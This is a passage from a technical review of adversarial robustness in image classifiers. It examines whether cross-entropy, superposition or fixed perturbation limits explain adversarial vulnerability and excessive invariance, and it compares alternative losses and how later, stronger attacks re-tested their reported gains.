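Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises each of the others by 0.1 makes a change of length 1. This also raises the network's reading of the first feature by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, even though the attacker did not change that feature directly.

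In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each one is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by varying how often features were active. Across the 30 networks they trained, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training lowered both. The networks were trained with mean squared error, not cross-entropy.

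Stevinson and colleagues report the opposite case, a network trained with cross-entropy that showed no vulnerability. In their synthetic task, the correct class is the one with the most evidence in its favour, so they could compute the true class after any perturbation. They trained two versions of the network, both with cross-entropy. PGD found adversarial examples when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts at each attack size found none when it had one dimension per class. This shows that a network trained with cross-entropy can be robust. It doesn't show that such networks usually are, because the task is very simple and a linear network can solve it exactly.

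The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Nobody can switch superposition off in them, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They took ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training and trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which is consistent with those networks having less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from about 126 to 351.

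Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes' logits. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary networks have hundreds of dimensions there and are still vulnerable, so overlap between classes in the last layer is probably not their main weakness. Strong weight decay can bring the overlap back, because it makes a network use fewer of its dimensions. Overlaps in earlier layers might also matter, but to study them researchers first have to identify the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Stevinson and colleagues' formula for the best attack doesn't by itself establish superposition as the cause, because the formula holds for any linear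 network, whether or not its features overlap.

Superposition is another possible explanation for the results of the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations work as training data because they activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another inside the network. If networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, as Stevinson and colleagues found, a perturbation made for one network could help train another even if the photographs contain no separate set of brittle patterns. The results are consistent with both explanations.

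## Whether networks trained with other losses withstand strong attacks

If brittle features or superposition cause adversarial examples, a network trained on ordinary photographs should be vulnerable whichever loss it uses. If cross-entropy is the main cause, training on the same photographs with another loss should produce a network that withstands attack. Researchers have tried this many times since 2018, and most reported large gains in robustness. Where someone later used a stronger attack, most of the gain disappeared, as with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss.

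### Losses that even out the wrong classes

Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed reverse cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{RCE}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y} \log p_k .$$

This loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of zero and every wrong class an equal probability. After training, the researchers reverse the sign of every logit, so that the correct class gets the highest probability. They wanted equal probabilities for the wrong classes because this confines the features of ordinary images to a thin region, which makes it easier for a separate detector to flag images whose features fall outside it.

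Reverse cross-entropy differs little from cross-entropy. It is softmax cross-entropy with a different label, and the logits can still grow without limit. With two classes it is identical to ordinary cross-entropy, since reversing the signs of the logits swaps the two probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained with reverse cross-entropy misclassified 7.02% of test images, compared with 7.13% for ordinary cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues attacked both networks with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also tries to fool the detector of adversarial images. The average root-mean-square change to a colour value, on the 0–255 scale, was 1.26 for the ordinary network and 3.89 for the reverse cross-entropy network, where 12% of the altered images still failed to fool the detector. But the usual limit of 8/255 allows a root-mean-square change of up to 8, so an average of 3.89 gives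 little reason to expect robustness at that limit.

Guided complement entropy also evens out the wrong classes, but it trains the network forwards. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, define it for one image as

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = -\,p_y^{\alpha}\,\frac{H(q)}{\log(K-1)}, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_y}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{k\neq y} q_k \log q_k .$$

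The paper prints the opposite sign, which would favour wrong answers. The entropy $H(q)$ is largest when the wrong classes are equally likely. The factor $p_y^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1/3$ in the robustness tests, gives the entropy little weight until the network assigns the correct class a reasonable probability. When the wrong classes are equally likely, the loss is $-p_y^\alpha$, and its gradient on the correct logit is $-\alpha p_y^\alpha(1-p_y)$. For a confident network, this is about a third of the cross-entropy gradient and, like that gradient, it shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

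Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and attacked both networks with a perturbation limit of 0.04, or about 10/255.

| Attack | Cross-entropy, % | Guided complement entropy, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign method, 1 step | 14.76 | 41.22 |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 0.25 | 19.59 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0 | 5.91 |

The new loss appears to add 26 points of robust accuracy under the weakest of these attacks but only 6 under the strongest. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not limit the size of the perturbation, was 0.8%. Even without a re-test by another group, these figures show that the network is vulnerable.

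### Losses found by evolution

Instead of designing a loss by hand, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, let an evolutionary algorithm search for one. Their method, TaylorGLO, writes the loss as

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k P(t_k, o_k),$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $o_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, and $P$ is a cubic polynomial with 12 adjustable parameters. The algorithm samples sets of parameters, trains a network briefly with each, and concentrates later samples around those that gave the best validation accuracy.

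Once a network has nearly memorised an example, gradient descent on an evolved loss moves its output away from complete certainty, whereas cross-entropy always moves it closer. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen expected less confident networks to be more robust. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the evolved losses were more accurate than cross-entropy networks at every attack strength tested, but the only attack used was the one-step fast gradient sign method.

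They then ran the search again and selected losses for accuracy under the same attack, which improved the results further. Selecting losses this way makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it favours anything that makes a single gradient step fail, including gradient masking. They also found that the new networks kept their accuracy better under random changes to their weights, but adversarial attacks change the image instead.

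### Random codewords

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, dropped both cross-entropy and the softmax. They gave each class a codeword $c_y$, a list of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1, and trained the network to reproduce it:

$$L = \frac{1}{128}\,\|\tanh(z) - c_y\|^2 .$$

The network has 128 outputs and predicts the class with the nearest codeword. Two random codewords are typically about 9.2 ± 0.5 apart, so the targets are nearly equidistant, like the centres in the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

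Saito and Roy compared this network with one trained on cross-entropy and with one that kept the softmax but used squared error. All three were DenseNets with about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy under attacks with perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit.

| Attack | Cross-entropy, % | Squared error with softmax, % | Squared error with codewords, % |
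|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign method, 1 step | 19.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 4.2 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 4.1 | 60.8 | 83.9 |

The codeword network's strong result in the last row may be due to gradient masking. Forty steps of PGD should do at least as well as a single step, but they did much worse against this network, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The attack probably failed because of its objective. For networks trained on squared error, Saito and Roy had adapted their attack software to maximise that error, which moves the output away from the correct codeword but not necessarily towards another one. The same mistake inflated the early results for the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

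Saito and Roy also built a better attack. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack assumes that the largest output marks the predicted class, which isn't true of a network with 128 outputs and ten classes. Their version compares distances to codewords instead. On CIFAR-10, with the same starting constant, it reached a randomly chosen wrong class 86.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the standard attack. Both attacks succeeded every time against the cross-entropy network. Neither attack limits the size of the perturbation, so the new attack's 13.2% failure rate probably reflects failed searches rather than safe images.

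They also calculated, without running an attack, upper limits on how much each convolutional layer could magnify a change in its input. These limits were up to three times smaller with squared error than with cross-entropy. Smaller limits would make a network harder to fool if the gap between its outputs stayed the same, but cross-entropy also tends to produce larger gaps, which could offset the benefit.

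### Error-correcting codes

Engineers use error-correcting codes to recover a message after noise has flipped some of its bits. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to classification. In their best system, each class has a codeword of 16 values, each +1 or −1, and four separate networks output four values each. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, give the rule that turns the 16 outputs into class probabilities:

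$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_j \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_j,\ 0)} ,$$

where $C_k$ is the codeword of class $k$. Any two codewords differ in exactly eight places. If the network outputs the correct codeword perfectly, the dot product is 16 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Flipping four of the eight differing bits produces a tie at 8, so an attacker who flips whole bits must flip at least five. In an ordinary network, by contrast, raising one wrong logit far enough is sufficient.

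The weakness of this argument is that the attacker changes pixels rather than bits. Every output depends on the same image, so one perturbation can push many outputs in the wrong direction at once, whereas random noise flips bits more or less independently. Verma and Swami used separate networks to make such joint errors less likely.

At first, the results seemed to support the idea. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 29% of images, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. Reported accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.031 was 57%. The published NeurIPS 2019 meta-review called the results "very promising".

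Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because Verma and Swami also reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attack can turn every image the same plain grey, which would reduce accuracy to 10%. Verma and Swami saw accuracy fall steeply as the allowed change grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

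The fault was in the code, which applied a sigmoid to each network's output, took the logarithm and fed the result into a softmax. The attack then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. This chain of operations is numerically unstable. For instance, the sigmoid of 17 rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attacker gets no gradient from that bit. For a sufficiently negative input, the sigmoid becomes 0, and its logarithm is infinite.

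Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the version they attacked, and replaced the cross-entropy objective with the difference between logits. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted an image as broken if any of the 100 steps produced a wrong answer. This brought accuracy below 5%. Most of the drop from 57% came from repairing the gradient, and the rest from a more thorough search.

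Zhang and colleagues independently broke the codes with an attack that works on the bits' values before the tanh. Each step changes the image to improve the bit that agrees least with the target codeword, until every bit agrees by a chosen amount. With 100 iterations per search, the attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class for 69.3% of CIFAR-10 images. A longer search with up to 2,000 iterations raised this to 98.6%, so anyone who stopped early would have overestimated the network's robustness.

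The codes may still help slightly. Successful perturbations changed each colour value by about 3.1 steps out of 255, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary network. These figures are converted from the signal-to-noise ratios that Zhang and colleagues give. Zhang and colleagues call the gain in security minor. It also can't be credited to the loss alone, because an ordinary classifier, unlike the one that uses codes, is a single network.

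*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reported up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. That comparison predates both re-tests, so its baseline was a defence that stronger attacks soon broke. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the output codes. Better codes could separate the classes further, but every bit would still depend on the same pixels.

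### A guaranteed margin for the square loss

The square loss is a better test of the case against cross-entropy than any of these specially designed losses, because it is simple and does not keep falling as the outputs grow. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* that, under certain conditions, the square loss keeps the decision boundary away from the data.

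Their theorem concerns two classes with labels ±1 and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. The inputs have length 1, and every possible member of one class is at least $2\gamma$ from every possible member of the other, though the classes can have any shape. With $n$ training examples, the theorem gives a probability of at least

$$1 - \delta - C_1 e^{-C_2 n}$$

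that the network classifies every possible input correctly and that its boundary is at least a distance $C$ from all of them. The constant $C$ is positive and does not depend on $n$. Making the network wider reduces $\delta$.

Three assumptions matter most:

- The network is extremely wide compared with the number of examples, and the learning rate is small. It then behaves almost linearly in its weights, and its features barely change during training.
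- The data have a density that is bounded above and stays above some positive level wherever inputs can occur. With enough examples, every possible input therefore has a training example nearby.
- The trained network's complexity stays below a fixed limit, however many examples there are. Hu and colleagues note that a fixed limit on how fast the output changes with the input, a Lipschitz bound, could replace this assumption.

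The theorem depends mostly on its last assumption, which limits how quickly the output can change. Suppose training brings the output close to +1 on the positive examples. Since every possible positive input is near an example, and the output can't change quickly, the output is at least ½ on the whole class. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every positive input is at least $1/(2L)$ from the boundary, where the output is zero. The proof uses a slightly more general form of smoothness, but the reasoning is the same. If a network is vulnerable to tiny perturbations, its output changes quickly relative to the gap between classes, and the theorem assumes that this doesn't happen.

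The theorem also doesn't show that cross-entropy does worse. Suppose the wide network is exactly linear in its weights, and training with either loss starts from zero without regularisation. Gradient descent on the square loss finds the smallest weights that give every example a score of exactly 1 in the correct direction. Soudry and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy weights, after rescaling, approach the smallest weights that give every example a score of *at least* 1. The square-loss weights also satisfy this looser condition, so the cross-entropy weights can't be larger. Smaller weights mean a smoother output in this setting, so the guarantee for cross-entropy is at least as good. Cross-entropy may take impractically long to reach these weights, but the theorem doesn't compare training times either.

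The paper contains two slips that affect how to read the result. One listed assumption makes the regularisation grow with $n$, but the theorem requires it to shrink to zero. Hu and colleagues probably meant the growing version only for their results on noisy labels. They also say the theorem implies $\ell_\infty$ robustness, but they multiply the $\ell_2$ margin by $\sqrt d$ where they should divide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an $\ell_2$ margin of 1 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ margin of only 0.018, or less than 5/255.

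### The square loss under AutoAttack

Hu and colleagues also trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They changed only the loss, apart from choosing the better of two settings for learning rate and batch size. They averaged the results over five runs. Their targets for the square loss were equally spaced points on a sphere, the same arrangement that the Max-Mahalanobis loss uses, apart from scale.

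| Network and loss | Accuracy, % | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, square loss | 95.0 | 30.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, square loss | 95.0 | 37.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 0 |
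| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 79.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, square loss | 78.9 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, square loss | 79.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 | under 0.1 | 0 |

The square loss seems to add 6 to 36 points of accuracy against 100 steps of PGD at 2/255. Under AutoAttack, it adds 1.4 to 5 points. At 4/255, no network keeps more than 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and at 8/255 they all drop to zero. Hu and colleagues call the advantage consistent and significant, which is fair at 2/255, and they acknowledge that these networks are far from robust.

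Hu and colleagues knew that maximising the square loss makes a poor attack, as does maximising the Max-Mahalanobis loss. They first tried an attack on the angle between the output and the correct target, which worked much better. For the PGD figures in the table, they instead estimated a probability $\hat p_k$ for each class, applied a softmax to these estimates, and maximised the cross-entropy.

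That objective has a weakness of its own, which may explain why AutoAttack did so much better. A softmax hardly distinguishes between numbers that all lie near or between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for the correct class, 0.4 for its closest rival and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. The cross-entropy gradient then gives the rival a weight of 0.13 and the other eight classes a combined weight of 0.72. The attack therefore works mostly to raise classes that have no chance of overtaking the correct one. AutoAttack includes an attack based on differences between logits, which avoids this problem, and another that uses no gradients.

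Tests with random noise, which also don't use gradients, suggest that the square loss helps only slightly, if at all. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet's accuracy was 88.5% with the square loss and 84.8% with cross-entropy. For ResNet-18, the accuracies were nearly the same, at 90.1% and 90.0%.

Comparing networks trained with the square loss to networks trained with cross-entropy is close to a controlled test of whether cross-entropy is to blame. The square loss raises accuracy by a few points against perturbations a quarter of the usual size, but not against those of the usual size.

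### Networks that never used cross-entropy

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as a distance or a price, and usually trains on squared error. There is no class to change, so an adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a large error in the prediction. Saito and Roy's codeword network and Hu and colleagues' square-loss networks are regression networks in this sense, with a final rule that turns the predicted numbers into a class.

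Simple arithmetic shows why a regression network can be vulnerable. Suppose its prediction changes by only 0.01 when any single colour value goes from 0 to 1. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, each in the direction that raises the prediction, changes it by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

The calculation depends on how steeply the prediction responds to the input, and not on the loss that produced the network.

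Experiments have also found that networks trained with squared error can be vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability rose with superposition in small networks trained to reconstruct their inputs using mean squared error. In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked networks that play Atari games, including some trained by deep Q-learning, which fits predictions of future reward with a squared error and uses no class labels. Small changes to the screen image sharply reduced their scores.

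These cases can't show how much cross-entropy contributes to the vulnerability of image classifiers, because the tasks differ as well as the loss.

### Reported and re-tested results

The table collects the CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on unaltered images. Percentages are accuracies under attack unless the table says otherwise.

| Loss or target | Original result | Original attack | Stronger or later test |
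|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy | Average distortion of 3.89, against 1.26 for cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | None known |
| Guided complement entropy | 41.2% at 0.04 | Fast gradient sign method | 5.9% under PGD, by Chen and colleagues |
| Evolved losses (TaylorGLO) | Better than cross-entropy at every strength | Fast gradient sign method | None known |
| Squared error with random codewords | 83.9% at 0.1 | PGD, 40 steps | 39.0% under the basic iterative method, by Saito and Roy |
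| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Gradient attack on cross-entropy | Under 5%, by Tramèr and colleagues |
| Square loss, Wide ResNet | 37.5% at 2/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 5.4% under AutoAttack, by Hu and colleagues |
| Square loss, Wide ResNet | 7.9% at 8/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 0% under AutoAttack, by Hu and colleagues |

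## Whether resisting small perturbations makes excessive invariance worse

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy for networks that ignore meaningful changes to their input, while Nar and colleagues blamed it for networks that are sensitive to small, irrelevant ones. Fixing one of these failures could make the other worse. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label resists all perturbations but misclassifies every image from any other class.

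Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that something similar happens to real networks trained to resist perturbations of a limited size. The same five researchers developed the argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). In the later paper, an invariance-based example must also differ from the original input by no more than a set amount. Without this limit, an attacker who starts from an 8 could pick any ordinary digit that the network misreads as an 8.

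### Why a fixed distance forces errors

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different true class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta) \neq o(x)\},$$

counting only images that people can assign to some class. Suppose a network classifies $x$ correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, that region contains an image of another class, and the network gets it wrong. This holds for any network, however people trained it.

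For example, let the input be a single number whose true class is A below 0 and B above it. The training set has one A example at −5 and one B example at 1, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 5 for the first and 1 for the second. Suppose training makes the classifier constant within a chosen distance of each example and puts a single boundary between the two examples.

| Limit around −5 | Limit around 1 | Possible positions of the boundary | Errors |
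|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Anywhere from −4 to 0 | Possible, but not forced |
| 3 | 3 | Only −2 | Every input between −2 and 0 |
| 5 | 1 | Only 0 | None |

With a limit of 1, the boundary could end up at −3.5. An attacker could then change the classifier's prediction by moving the A example from −5 to −3, where the true class is still A. With a limit of 3, the classifier fits both training examples and withstands every permitted attack on them, but it wrongly classifies −1 as B. No single limit for both examples guarantees the correct boundary.

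The boundary at −2 also has the widest margin, which is what Nar and colleagues wanted training to find. The widest margin is the wrong target here because the B example lies much closer to the true boundary than the A example does.

Distances between images have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of $\ell_2$ length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network that ignores all changes of that length therefore misses the pineapple, and one that responds to all of them also responds to the noise.

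Below $\varepsilon^*$, the two kinds of robustness need not conflict. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a tradeoff for linear maps that respond much more strongly in some directions than in others. Suppose a map multiplies changes by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. Dividing the whole map by 10 reduces the first factor to 1, but also reduces the second to 0.01, so the map barely responds in that direction. But training could instead reduce the 10 to 1 and leave the 0.1 unchanged. As the 2019 paper notes, the largest and smallest responses of a general linear map are independent.

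### Digits that changed class within the limit

To test the argument, the researchers needed images whose true class had been changed by perturbations within the limit. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks already withstood large perturbations. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the $\ell_\infty$ limits were 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black pixels beside it to 0.4, which removes most of the contrast.

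Their algorithm takes a digit and searches the training images of other classes for a close match, after slightly rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them. It then moves each pixel as far towards the matching image as the limit allows. Another version, which can change a few pixels by any amount, groups the differing pixels into clusters and looks for a subset that changes the digit, such as the strokes that turn an 8 into a 3. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. None of these methods uses the network under test.

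Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Under the stated rule, an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Success rate, % |
|---|---:|
| Few pixels, by algorithm | 55 |
| Up to 0.3, by algorithm | 21 |
| Up to 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| Up to 0.4, by algorithm | 37 |
| Up to 0.4, by hand | 88 |

Some of these rates are probably based on a looser definition of success. For the few-pixel attack, the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes out of 100, with 34 digits keeping their original label and 18 undecided. With 55 successes instead of 48, the total would be 107. The 55 may include every digit whose most common label changed, which is the rule the researchers used to select images for testing networks.

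The next table shows how often networks and people gave the same label to the digits that the algorithm had successfully changed. ABS classifies a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3, % | Agreement with people at 0.3, % | Agreement with people at 0.4, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
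| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 51 |
| ABS | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ limit of 2 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 16 |

Every defended network agreed with people less often than the undefended one. But only 21 digits changed class at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The baseline score also depends on which undefended network the researchers chose. In the 2019 version, the baseline agreed with people on none of the 0.3 examples and 54% of the few-pixel examples, where ABS scored 58%. The 2020 baseline scored 33% and 80%. With the earlier baseline, the trade-off would be hard to see in these comparisons.

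A better-controlled experiment used one architecture and varied only the perturbation limit in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The excessive invariance also extended beyond the training limit, although the robustness didn't. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy under PGD at 0.3, but it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples of that size.

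Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the algorithm at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when that label no longer fits the image.

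In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off on MNIST. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 raised their network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once, using 500 altered digits that ten people had relabelled, gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement. Each figure comes from only 100 test images and the scores fluctuated during training, but the result suggests that correct labels can recover much of the lost agreement.

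### Features that are too robust

These networks did well on ordinary test images even though they ignored real changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a dataset but are more robust than the true class. These features are the opposite of the brittle ones that Ilyas and colleagues described.

In a simplified version of their example, an input has two features. The sign of $x_1 = \pm\tfrac12$ defines the true class. The other feature, $x_2 = \pm 1$, has the same sign as $x_1$ with probability

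$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}.$$

Among all possible inputs, $k$ might be 100, so $x_2$ would agree with the class only 50.5% of the time and be almost useless for predicting it. But people who build datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which can strengthen such accidental correlations. If $k$ is 1.1 in the dataset, $x_2$ agrees with the class about 95.5% of the time.

A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then has 95.5% accuracy. It keeps that accuracy under any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to 0.99, because such a change cannot flip the sign of $x_2$. But changing $x_1$ by just over 0.5 flips its sign and therefore the true class. The classifier looks extremely robust when measured against the original labels, even though an attacker can always change the true class without changing the prediction.

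MNIST probably has features like this. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly changes that number because most pixels are almost black or almost white. Normal test images don't expose the problem because they are as clean as the training images.

If people know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

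### Photographs that people also misread

The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is only about a tenth of the smaller MNIST limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) studied whether an image's true class can change within the CIFAR-10 limit. They examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

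By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of them (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network did.

The attack did not cause all of that 10% error, because the three people also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered images. They were right on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images and about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions. They also knew the purpose of the study. Still, if the 280 or so deceptive images do show a new class, a network with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to misclassify nearly 3% of the attacked test set. The network in the study changed its answer on these images as people did, so it was not too invariant on them,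 but the benchmark counted those changes as failures.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar result at 8/255, in which an audience misread attacked images the same way the network did. But that result involved only two images and a limited choice of classes.

These studies show that the true class can change within the usual limit, but the evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes networks that classify photographs too invariant. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured networks' confidence across triangles whose corners were a source photograph and two images that look like other classes but that the network still gives the source's label. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.83 across these triangles, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary one. However, the two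 networks were tested on different triangles, and the adversarially trained network's corner images matched the photographs of other classes less closely. The adversarially trained version of DeiT, a transformer, was less confident than the ordinary version, at 0.59 compared with 0.68.

Adversarial training mostly does well in studies of what people recognise. Feather and colleagues found that it made their models' metamers more recognisable, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers, so something about the training other than robustness itself seems to help.

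Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while keeping the network's score for the reference image's class similar. Twenty-five people sorted the results into 12 categories. They recognised more of the images found for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but the advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in deep layers instead of pixels. The searches weren't limited to small changes, so their results don't contradict the MNIST trade-off. A network can share more of people's invariances in general and still give the same output when a small change to a particular image changes its true class.

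Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice agreed with one network in a pair and disagreed with the other, so the result shows only that no network was clearly closer to people than the rest.

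Seventeen other adversarially trained networks provide a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. But the researchers did not test any ordinary networks, so the gap may not be due to adversarial training.

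### The loss or the limit

The forced errors come from the fixed limit, because adversarial training gives every image within it the original image's label. If the true class has changed, that label is wrong, and cross-entropy penalises the network for giving the right answer. Any other loss that uses those labels, including the square loss, would do the same. Rauter and colleagues used cross-entropy throughout, yet their networks' agreement with people fell and partly recovered as the training images and labels changed.

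Cross-entropy could still contribute when the limit is small. Few digits are likely to change class within 0.1, so forced errors probably don't explain why networks trained at such limits agreed with people less often than an undefended network. At these limits, the training objective lets a network use either the features that define the class or overly robust ones, and the loss may affect which ones it learns. The 2019 paper mentions cross-entropy and ReLU activations only as possible sources of excessive invariance. Repeating the experiment at each limit with the square loss would help separate the effects, but neither group did this.

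Independence cross-entropy, the objective that moves class information out of the nuisance variables, would not prevent forced errors if combined with adversarial training at too large a perturbation limit, because the network would still learn from the same wrong labels. Without adversarial training, the objective might reduce the network's reliance on overly robust features. In the two-feature example, it would encourage the logits to include $x_1$ as well as $x_2$, but the network could still base its answer on $x_2$ alone.

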